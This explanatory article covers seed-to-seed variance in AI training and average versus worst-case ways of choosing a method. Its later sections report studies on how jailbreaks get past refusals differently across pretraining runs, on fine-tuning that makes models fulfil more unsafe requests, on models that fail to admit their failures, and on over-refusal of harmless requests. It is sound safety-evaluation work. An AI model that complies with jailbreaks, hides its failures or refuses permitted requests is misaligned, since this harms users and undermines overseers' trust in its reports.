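# Choosing AI training methods by average performance or by their worst outcomes

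## What do average and worst-case mean when a training method is chosen?

A training method is the full recipe for making a model: the data, the objective, the learning algorithm and all of its settings. Each training run follows the recipe once and produces one model. Because several steps depend on chance, repeating the run produces a slightly or even substantially different model. Developers choosing between two methods usually compare their average scores on a set of tests. The average is one summary of the range of models a method can produce. Other summaries cover only the worst models in that range, and they can rank the two methods in the opposite order.

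### One draw from a distribution

Choosing a training method therefore means choosing a probability distribution over models. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) showed this distribution by training each of their image classifiers and forecasting models 100 times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's controlled randomness. This produced a histogram of scores for each configuration. They note that most studies use only three to ten runs.

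Developers rarely train large models repeatedly with different random seeds. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, cite a project in which a single run of a 7-billion-parameter language model took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-center GPU, and the leading models are far larger. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a framework for evaluating language models, treats repeated seeds as requiring too much compute at large scale and instead measures how much scores vary over the last few checkpoints (saved states) of one run. This takes little compute, but it only shows how stable that run was near its end, and a run can be stable even when the resulting model is poor.

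The developer of a large model typically trains it only once. The choice of method determines the distribution of possible models, but the developer gets just one model from that distribution, which may perform better or worse than the average.

### Where the chance comes in

Some of the randomness is deliberate. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a shuffled order, and image models often see randomly altered copies of their training pictures. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports an experiment that varied one of these three sources at a time and fixed the other two. With one pass through the data, any single source still produced 60 to 75% of the variance in test accuracy that all three produced together. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so the sources' effects overlap, and fixing only one source does little to reduce the variance.

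Reinforcement learning adds a source of variation between training runs that compounds. The model attempts a task, training strengthens whatever earned a reward, and the altered model makes the next attempts. A lucky or unlucky early attempt can therefore change what the model tries later. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* by restoring one complete training state from halfway through a run, keeping the data order, and changing only the random sampling of later attempts. In the test with the widest spread, out of eight, ten continuations produced models that admitted their failures anywhere from 11% to 88% of the time.

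The hardware also introduces randomness that fixing the seed doesn't remove. Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round after every operation, so the order of a sum matters. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each result is rounded back down, but adding the 4s together first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs split long sums into thousands of parallel pieces. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models from China, traces much of the nondeterminism in training to "atomic" additions, in which many processors add into the same memory cell in whatever order they reach it. The discrepancy starts small, at 0.003% for one operation in a test that *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes. But Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*,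 found that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, although the sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on.

An experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how little a seed determines. They repeated the pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) of a 1-billion-parameter language model twice from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. They gave all the models the same safety training and compared which jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) worked on each one. The correlation was 0.844 between models pretrained separately from the same seed, only slightly higher than the 0.814 between models from different seeds. Models that came from a single pretraining run had a correlation of 0.985.

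Engineers can remove hardware noise. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic GPU code with "minimal performance overhead". Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that this kind of determinism means identical results on the same machine. Reproducing results exactly on different kinds of hardware is a stronger requirement, and meeting it made training their 1-billion-parameter model about five times slower than with standard optimized software.

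With a fixed seed and deterministic hardware, a recipe gives the same model every time, but a developer choosing a method still has to consider the distribution of models across seeds. Before the run, the developer does not know which model seed 17 will give, and seed 17 is no more representative of the method than seed 18. Any later change to the recipe, however trivial, is also a new draw from that distribution. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and changed only how the computer split each batch of data into smaller pieces. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the models' reporting habits still changed a lot.

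Anyone who reports the spread of a method's results has to state what varied between runs. Coakley and Gundersen held hardware, software and data splits constant, so their histograms show only the effect of random seeds. A developer who expects to retrain next year on new machines faces a distribution of results that also includes the effect of changing hardware.

### Runs, inputs and repeated answers

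Scores also vary after training has ended, and this variation is easily mistaken for a difference between training runs. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) trained ten game-playing agents per algorithm, each from a different random seed, and had every finished agent play 100 games. On the Atari game Seaquest, one algorithm's ten agents had much the same wide distribution of scores. Someone who watched only two or three games per agent would have seen ten different averages and wrongly attributed the differences to the seeds. On Space Invaders, another algorithm's scores formed two clusters when the games of all ten agents were pooled, a pattern that could not have been found by studying one agent. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures variability across training runs separately from variability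 across repeated trials of one finished agent.

For language models the variation within one finished model splits again. Some questions are harder than others, and the same model can also give different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers to one question

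Scores vary with the choice of test questions even when every answer is deterministic. Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Across equally good sets of 100 questions, either model's score would have a standard deviation of about 5 points (√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5)), so the two-point lead is too small to show which model is better. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a ranking that changed when the evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500.

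Wang lists training seeds among the possible causes of varying answers. Someone choosing a method needs them in a term of their own, which a second use of the same law supplies:

total variance = variance between runs + average variance between inputs to one model + average variance between repeated answers to one input

"Inputs" here can also mean users, since different people bring different requests. The terms should be kept apart because the same average can come with very different worst cases. Suppose that 1% of all the answers a method's models would give are dangerous. Every run could produce a model that always fails on the same 1% of questions and never on the others. Most users would then see nothing wrong, while a few who ask only those questions would get a dangerous answer every time. Alternatively, every model could have a 1% chance of giving a dangerous answer to any question,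 in which case a person who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Or 99 runs in 100 could produce a flawless model and the remaining run a model that always fails. Almost any test would expose that model, but a developer who got it and skipped the test would face a disaster.

### The summaries

Write S for the score of the model that a training run ends in, with higher scores better. Before the run, S is a random quantity. The mean, or expected performance, weights each possible score s by its probability:

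E[S] = sum of s × P(S = s)

The quantile at level α is the score that a fraction α of runs fall at or below. More exactly:

Q(α) = the smallest s for which P(S ≤ s) ≥ α

Finance uses the same idea under the name value at risk, with the sign flipped so that losses come out positive. The quantile is a threshold, and as Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, complain, a threshold is indifferent to how bad things get beyond it. Their alternative is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes, which also goes by the name CVaR (conditional value at risk). With a sample of n runs, one sorts the scores and averages the lowest n × α of them, so for 100 runs and α = 10%, the worst ten. For a whole distribution, Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that it equals the average of all the quantiles up to α:

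CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ Q(u) du, for u from 0 to α

At α = 100% this is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks toward zero it approaches the minimum, the lowest score the method can produce. (The lowest score among the runs somebody happened to do is a different number, and it can only fall as they do more.)

Failure rates ask a yes-or-no question of each outcome, and there are two of them. The failure rate across runs is P(S < c), where c is a score that the developer requires. The failure rate across uses belongs to one finished model m:

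f(m) = P(unacceptable output, given model m)

This probability is taken over inputs and repeated answers. The two rates can be nested. For example, if f(m) must stay below one in a million, the failure rate across runs is the share of training runs that produce a model above that limit.

### Two methods, two rankings

For example, 95% of runs with method A might score 92 and the other 5% score 30, while half the runs with method B score 84 and half score 86.

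| Summary | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88.9 | 85 | A |
| 10% quantile | 92 | 84 | A |
| 10% CVaR | 61 | 84 | B |
| 5% quantile | 30 | 84 | B |
| 5% CVaR | 30 | 84 | B |
| Minimum | 30 | 84 | B |
| Share of runs below 80 | 5% | 0% | B |

A's mean of 88.9 is almost four points higher than B's, although no run of A gets that score. Clary and colleagues found the same pattern in real agents on the Atari game Q*bert, where one algorithm's mean was among the scores its agents reached least often. A's bad runs have little effect on its mean because they make up only 5% of the total. If they scored 0 instead of 30, A's mean would still be 87.4, so on a scale that stops at zero, no failure in 5% of runs could bring A's mean below B's.

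The 10% quantile, which is the highest score among the worst 10% of runs, also favors A, but it doesn't reflect how low A's bad runs score. Only 5% of A's runs are bad, so its quantile is 92 and would still be 92 if those runs scored 0. CVaR at the same level is the average score of the worst 10% of runs. Half of these runs score 30 and half score 92, so A's CVaR is 61.

When α falls from 10% to 5%, A's quantile jumps straight from 92 to 30. The value at exactly 5% depends on convention. Acerbi and Tasche distinguish a lower quantile, which is 30 here and matches the definition above, from an upper one, which is 92. At 5.1% both are 92. CVaR instead falls continuously, from 61 at 10% to 40.3 at 6%, 31.2 at 5.1% and 30 at 5%. If a method has rare bad runs, a developer who reports only a single quantile can unintentionally hide them with a small change in α.

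CVaR still requires choosing α. For any α of 5% or more, A's CVaR is 92 − 3.1/α, which equals B's 84 at α = 38.75%. Averaging over the worst third of runs therefore favors B, while averaging over the worst half favors A.

Chan and colleagues write CVaR as the mean of all scores at or below the quantile. This is correct for smooth distributions but not for A. A's 10% quantile is 92, and every run scores at or below 92, so the formula returns the plain mean, 88.9. Acerbi and Tasche's version counts only enough of the 92s to fill the worst tenth. CVaR also has the same units as the score, so it cannot compare a classifier's accuracy with a forecaster's error. Coakley and Gundersen therefore counted outliers instead.

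The numbers for A and B are invented, but Chan and colleagues found that real algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. Both rankings in the table are calculated correctly, but they suit different people. A team that trains hundreds of small forecasting models a year will average close to the mean, bad runs included. A developer that can afford only one run, for a model that millions of people will use, gets either 92 or 30. If the developer tests the finished model before release and notices a 30, it may be able to discard the model and pay for another run.

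## How much do scores differ between runs of the same training method?

For most language models that researchers have trained several times, average benchmark scores differ between runs by a point or two. Scores can differ much more after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, on individual skills, and on inputs unlike the training data.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that results in deep reinforcement learning changed with the random seed as well as with the code and settings. A year later, Clary and colleagues found score distributions that an average describes badly. Some had two peaks, and some agents' scores on the Atari game Breakout covered nearly every value possible on the first level. The mean was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, which looks precise but gives little idea of the score in any one game. They also warned against judging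 a method by its best run, because the maximum favors methods with a wide spread. For example, if one method's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, and another's follow one with a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of three runs will average about 84.2 for the first method and 82.8 for the second.

D'Amour and colleagues (2022) described a problem they called underspecification, in which many different models fit the training data and do equally well on an ordinary test. Runs with the same test score can therefore behave differently when conditions change. For example, one run might produce an image classifier that recognizes cows by their shape, while another produces one that relies on the grass cows usually stand on. Both would work on farm photographs, but the second would fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

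### Loss and average accuracy

A language model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained five 300-million-parameter models with different initial weights and data orders. The standard deviation of their loss on held-out text was 0.0082. The curve they fitted to models of different sizes gives a loss of about 3.60 at 300 million parameters and 3.51 at 600 million. Doubling the model's size therefore lowers the loss by about 0.09, roughly ten times the standard deviation between runs. Varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072, so fixing one of the two removes little of the variation.

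Average accuracy is fairly stable too. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, accuracy was similar across seeds, except that two of the ten largest models scored more than two standard deviations from the average. Only those two runs had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss), so a developer watching the loss would have had a warning about both.

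*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports similar stability for 3-billion-parameter models. With ordinary pretraining, three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a group of benchmarks. Training on artificial data beforehand raised these averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so one run per method would have been enough to see the gain. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the extra stage changed the score by −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a single pair of runs could have suggested either that it helped or that it hurt.

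### Equal scores, different answers

Models with the same accuracy don't necessarily get the same questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of models trained from different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25%, this means that two models choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, near step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models were just beginning to give non-random answers.

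Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed this through training. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token (a word or part of one) the same probability, and grows as their predictions move apart:

KL(p₁, p₂) = sum over tokens w of p₁(w) × log(p₁(w) / p₂(w))

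The comparison averages the difference between models' predictions over a sample of text and over pairs of PolyPythias models, with five seeds per size. The models start out alike because an untrained model gives all tokens nearly equal probability. Between about step 16 and step 256, they become more alike as they all learn which words are common. They then diverge sharply until about step 2,000, as each starts to use context in its own way. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest ones end training about as far apart as they began. The loss falls throughout, so models can get better at predicting text while growing less like each other.

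Models trained from different seeds agree most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they end training further apart than they started. Each rare token contributes little to the average loss, so runs can have almost identical losses and still behave differently in unusual contexts. Fehlauer and colleagues studied only small models. The larger models in their study became similar faster, so the disagreement may be weaker in today's leading models.

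### Skills that only some runs learn

Averages can also hide a skill that some runs acquire and others don't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add, then tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many network sizes, the scores formed two clusters, high for runs that had learned to do this and low for those that hadn't. Larger networks succeeded more often, so the average score rose fairly smoothly with size, but the most common score jumped suddenly from low to high. Someone who trains one network per size will often see a jump too, and may conclude that the skill requires a particular size when smaller networks sometimes learn it.

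Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model. To avoid pretraining 80 models, they made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer. They trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, some scored near 0% while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The copies near zero had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A version of the model three times as large learned the format every time with the 10% mixture. Because all the copies kept most of the same pretrained weights, full retraining could produce more variation.

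In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier text into each prediction. In the PolyPythias models, the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared suddenly, at different points in different runs. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The jump coincided with new attention patterns, and copying those patterns into the checkpoint saved just before the jump gave that checkpoint most of the ability.

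In both studies, larger models acquired a given skill more reliably. But developers also expect larger models to do harder things, and whether a model learns a skill that is only just possible at its size could still depend on the seed.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Some of the largest differences come from the later stages of training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, which means they trained an existing model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. They spent weeks comparing datasets and recipes before retraining one configuration with different seeds. The test questions stayed the same and the model always gave its most probable answer, so the differences below come from training.

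| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers had tested, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. One effect, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training, remained valid because they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

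The prompts asked for the answer on a separate final line, and the last column counts responses that lacked this line. Many of them still contained an answer elsewhere, which the scoring program tried to find, so part of the lost accuracy probably reflects formatting. In one comparison of logic scores, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" to most of them. Its results on the other kinds of statement did not change. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the threshold between answering "true" and "unknown", not as a lost ability. Other behavior hardly varied between the three models, which all reasoned in Greek and at similar length.

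Three runs are too few to estimate how often a bad one occurs. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 for the true value. Two runs near 76 and one at 68.7 could mean that a third of all runs go wrong. If only 5% did, a set of three would still include at least one bad run 14% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can be just as variable. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward rules, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. On its measure of faithful reasoning, the runs with the accuracy rule scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and those with the faithfulness rule scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by about 0.06, but the accuracy runs span 0.18, so a comparison of one run from each rule could have put either ahead.

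Large effects can still be visible despite the variation between seeds. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three reward rules for a model that learns to answer questions with a search tool. The rule that rewarded only exactly matching answers gave the lowest score at every seed. The other two rules gave partial credit, and which of them did better depended on the seed.

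Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, had AI agents choose the data for fine-tuning small language models over five rounds. On one 4-billion-parameter model, most standard deviations over three seeds were between one and three points, but they reached 5.6 on math with one agent and 6.9 on code with another. With that second agent, the average code score was 63.9, compared with 65.0 before fine-tuning, so the standard deviation was several times the average change. These figures may overstate the effect of the seed alone, because each repeat seems to have included the agent's choice of data. When Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint from the round that scored best on a separate set of tests, instead of the one from the last round, the standard deviation on math fell from 5.6 to 1.7.

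Scores vary much less between runs with other fine-tuning methods. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.58 points over three runs of a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with a gain of 3.51 points on its main measure. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two reinforcement learning runs differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, where they differed by 4.0. A developer therefore can't assume that the normal variation measured for somebody else's method applies to their own.

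### Separating training from testing

As with the Seaquest agents, some of the variation in language models' scores comes from testing rather than training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested each of nine finished models 20 times without retraining them. The models picked their words partly at random, and scores varied by up to 15 points on a math contest with 30 questions and up to 13 points on one with 40. They describe differences of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but with 30 independent answers the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so the larger figures are probably gaps between the highest and lowest scores. The gains from several recent training methods fell within the range of scores that one 1.5-billion-parameter model produced without retraining. Running the same model on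 different computing clusters changed its score on the 30-question contest by up to 8 points.

A developer who has measured how much scores vary across training runs and across repeated tests of one finished model can use the law of total variance to calculate how much of the variation comes from training. If the standard deviation is 5 points across training runs and 3 points across repeated tests, training accounts for a standard deviation of √(5² − 3²) = 4 points.

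Sometimes the differences between training runs are too small to distinguish from variation in testing. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points for repeated tests of finished models, even though each score averaged 32 answers per question. Three separate training runs of its method had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which testing alone could explain.

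Having a model always give its most probable answer removes most of this noise. With that setting, three tests of one model in *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) had standard deviations below 0.5 points. Scores still depend on the choice of questions, which *VANTAGE-Bench* treats as the main source of uncertainty in benchmark scores. Variation from training can be larger. For the 1,000-question Greek test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the margin from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at roughly twice that.

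### The case that most of this variation is harmless

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) argued that nearly all the variation between runs of standard image classifiers comes from luck with the choice of test pictures. Jordan trained 60,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, each for 64 passes through the data. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

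To test whether some of these networks were really better than others, Jordan divided the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. The quarter of the networks that scored highest on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second half. The top scorer among them did no better than average on the second half, so retraining many times and keeping the best scorer would have achieved almost nothing.

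The explanation is that the networks' errors are nearly independent. Some pictures are hard, and a certain share of runs gets each one wrong, but failing on one picture makes a run hardly more likely to fail on another. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. If εᵢ is the share of runs that fail on picture i, independent errors on n pictures give:

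variance of the test error = (1/n²) × sum of εᵢ × (1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Only the small excess reflects real differences in quality. Subtracting the variances as before gives √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points, and Jordan's more exact estimate is 0.033. Nearly all the networks would therefore have almost the same accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. For a method like this, a developer can compare averages and train once, since no run is noticeably bad. The learning rate (the size of each training step) with the highest mean accuracy also had the lowest variance, so tuning for the average helped with stability too.

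Jordan also found cases where the argument fails. After only 4 passes through the data, nearly all of the 0.56-point standard deviation reflected real differences between networks. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each on the same task, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Keeping the best of several runs of the larger model would therefore bring a real improvement. The seed differences that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found look more like this case than like CIFAR-10, because a swing from 3% to 41% in missing answer lines is far too large to be chance variation across independent questions.

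Scores can also vary more between runs when the test data differs from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated that their scores had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects, it was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. D'Amour and colleagues described the same pattern, although the differences here are still modest. Zhao and colleagues accept Jordan's result for tests that resemble the training data, but not for unfamiliar ones. They argue that performance on unfamiliar inputs can vary widely in larger models too, citing *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), a study that included ten 7-billion-parameter models differing only in their initial weights.

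Jordan's argument doesn't cover rare behavior, even on familiar inputs. Suppose the model from one run gives dangerous answers to 1 input in 100,000, and the model from another run does so for 20. The second model gives dangerous answers twenty times as often, but this adds only 0.019 percentage points to its error rate, well within the standard deviation of 0.033 points that Jordan considers negligible. Researchers can't detect a difference like this from average accuracy, so to learn whether runs differ in refusals or misaligned behavior, they have to count those behaviors directly.

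## How much does safety differ between runs of the same training method?

Repeating a training run usually changes a model's overall rate of unsafe answers by a few percentage points, but it has a larger effect on which requests get an unsafe answer. That second effect comes mostly from pretraining, which is the most expensive stage and the one developers repeat least.

### Repeating pretraining and safety training

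Chang and colleagues appear to be the first to compare jailbreaks across repeated pretraining runs. They started from 75 models with 1 billion parameters each, taken from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models. The models cover 25 data recipes, which are pretraining corpora that differ in their sources, filtering and mixture, with three pretraining runs per recipe, each using a different seed. The researchers gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Every resulting model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not.

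A model's vulnerability on a prompt is the share of its answers that are not refusals. If two models fail on the same prompts, their vulnerabilities correlate strongly, even when one model fails more often overall. But 20 answers give only a rough estimate, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues removed this noise with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

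corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two models' reliabilities, each calculated by comparing one half of a model's answers with the other half. For example, if both reliabilities are 0.95, a measured correlation of 0.76 becomes 0.80 after correction.

| What two models have in common | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
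| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. Both drops appeared for all 25 recipes. For the one recipe that Chang and colleagues tested further, the drop from a new pretraining run also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and after safety training on different data.

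Individual prompts show the same pattern. A prompt that got past one model at least nine times in ten got past a second model from the same pretraining run 75.0% of the time, compared with 60.9% for a model from another run on the same data and 58.7% for a model trained on different data. Each run's failures are so distinctive that 50 random prompts were enough to identify, with 98% accuracy, which of the 75 runs a model came from.

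Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone explains this pattern. Models that shared only one of the two correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for models that shared neither.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) contains an early sign of the same effect in reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models agreed substantially less when they came from different pretraining seeds. Those with the same pretraining seed also tended to overrate the same answers, so a developer who used one to check another would miss some of their shared errors.

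A developer who retrains a model from scratch can't rely on the old model's jailbreak tests. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how often each worked. The most effective template stayed first in 67% of comparisons after new safety training, but in only 27% after new pretraining. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, new pretraining reversed their order 25.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for new safety training.

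### Choosing a data recipe from one model

The data matters more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's vulnerability over all the jailbreak prompts, which gives its failure rate across uses for this set of inputs. They then divided the variance between models into three parts:

| Source of variance in the overall failure rate | Share | 95% interval |
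|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Safety-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

A single model's failure rate typically lies 3.4 points from its recipe's average, and the recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. About half of the variance is therefore due to chance, although the intervals are wide. In 23.4% of comparisons, testing one model per recipe ranked two recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages.

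A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. Suppose that the recipes' true averages follow a bell curve, and so do the differences between models from one recipe. If a share s of the variance comes from the recipe, the chance that one model from each of two random recipes ranks them wrongly is:

P(wrong order) = arccos(√s) / π

For s = 49%, the chance of a wrong order is 25%. At the two ends of the interval for s, it would be 39% and 18%. Training three models per recipe, each with its own pretraining run, reduces the typical error from 3.4 to 2.0 points and the chance of a wrong order to about 17%.

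These are averages over all pairs of recipes. The risk of ranking two recipes in the wrong order falls as the true difference between them grows. With one model per recipe, it is about 27% for a difference of 3 points and 2% for a difference of 10.

Repeating only the safety training is much cheaper, but it helps less because pretraining accounts for about 63% of the variance between models from one recipe (32 out of 51). A developer with one pretrained model per recipe would still have a typical error of about 2.7 points, even with unlimited repeats of the safety training.

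A developer comparing two pretraining corpora needs several pretraining runs on each. If it is comparing two safety-training methods for a pretrained model it already has, it can apply both to that model, so any effect of the pretraining run that is the same for both methods cancels out. The other method might still do better on a different pretrained model.

### Repeating only the later stages

Most other studies repeat fine-tuning on one pretrained model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on versions of two ordinary instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Every combination still made the models substantially more willing to fulfill a set of 440 unsafe requests, so the direction of the effect did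 not depend on the seed.

The size of the effect did vary between seeds. The gap was widest for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes through the data, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of this gap comes from testing, because the models chose their words partly at random. With 440 requests, this randomness gives each score a standard deviation of up to 2 points (√(0.78 × 0.22 / 440)), so the highest and lowest scores of five equally safe models would be less than 5 points apart on average. The 9-point gap is clearly larger, but it is the widest among the many combinations tested, so it probably includes some luck.

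Some safety measures vary more between runs than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8.0 points. A developer who measured only unsafe answers would consider these methods stable, even though users could notice the difference in refusals. In the reinforcement learning runs of Feng and colleagues, the share of failures that models admitted varied far more.

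*ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a 151-million-parameter Turkish model, found that the random seed mattered for some behaviors but hardly at all for others. Three models trained with the same new recipe but different seeds failed a test of the model's identity 46, 30 and 59 times. The model already released had failed 38 times, so the new recipe looked better with one seed and worse with the other two. But when the developers added a kind of training example that had been missing, correct refusals on another test rose from 34 to 64 out of 64 and stayed there for every seed. Filling a gap in the data can have a much larger effect than changing the seed, and a single run may then be enough to see the improvement.

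*DACE* (2026) presents a safety training method that pits an attacking model against a defending one, and it reports another large effect. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method's main safety gains over a similar method were 10 to 100 times the standard deviation over three seeds. The differences between the two methods on instruction following and on compliance with harmless requests were within noise. The results on two other models come from single runs, which can support a large safety gain if the spread between seeds is similar, but can't support small differences.

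In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether pretraining or fine-tuning gives language models cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two instruction datasets with three seeds, then measured 32 biases. The biases varied slightly more between seeds than MMLU scores did, and some were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

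Itzhak and colleagues compared the models' overall patterns of bias using the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. All three scores are low, so the groups overlap a lot, but pretraining had more influence than the fine-tuning data. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data, so this experiment can't show the effect of a new pretraining seed, unlike the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, which repeated pretraining on the same data.

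Models that look equally safe at one stage can also differ in safety later in training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model and gave each a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the copies were within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and instruction following. All six were then trained in the same way on people's preferences between answers. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had finished pretraining on web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had finished on safety-related text.

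The standard deviations over three seeds were 0.8 and 0.1 points. But the seeds changed only the stages after pretraining, so these figures leave out any chance variation from the final pretraining text. The other four copies did little or no better than the web-text copy, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the 8-point difference. A developer comparing the copies before the last stage would have found no reason to prefer one, so safety comparisons should use fully trained models.

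### Emergent misalignment on two seeds

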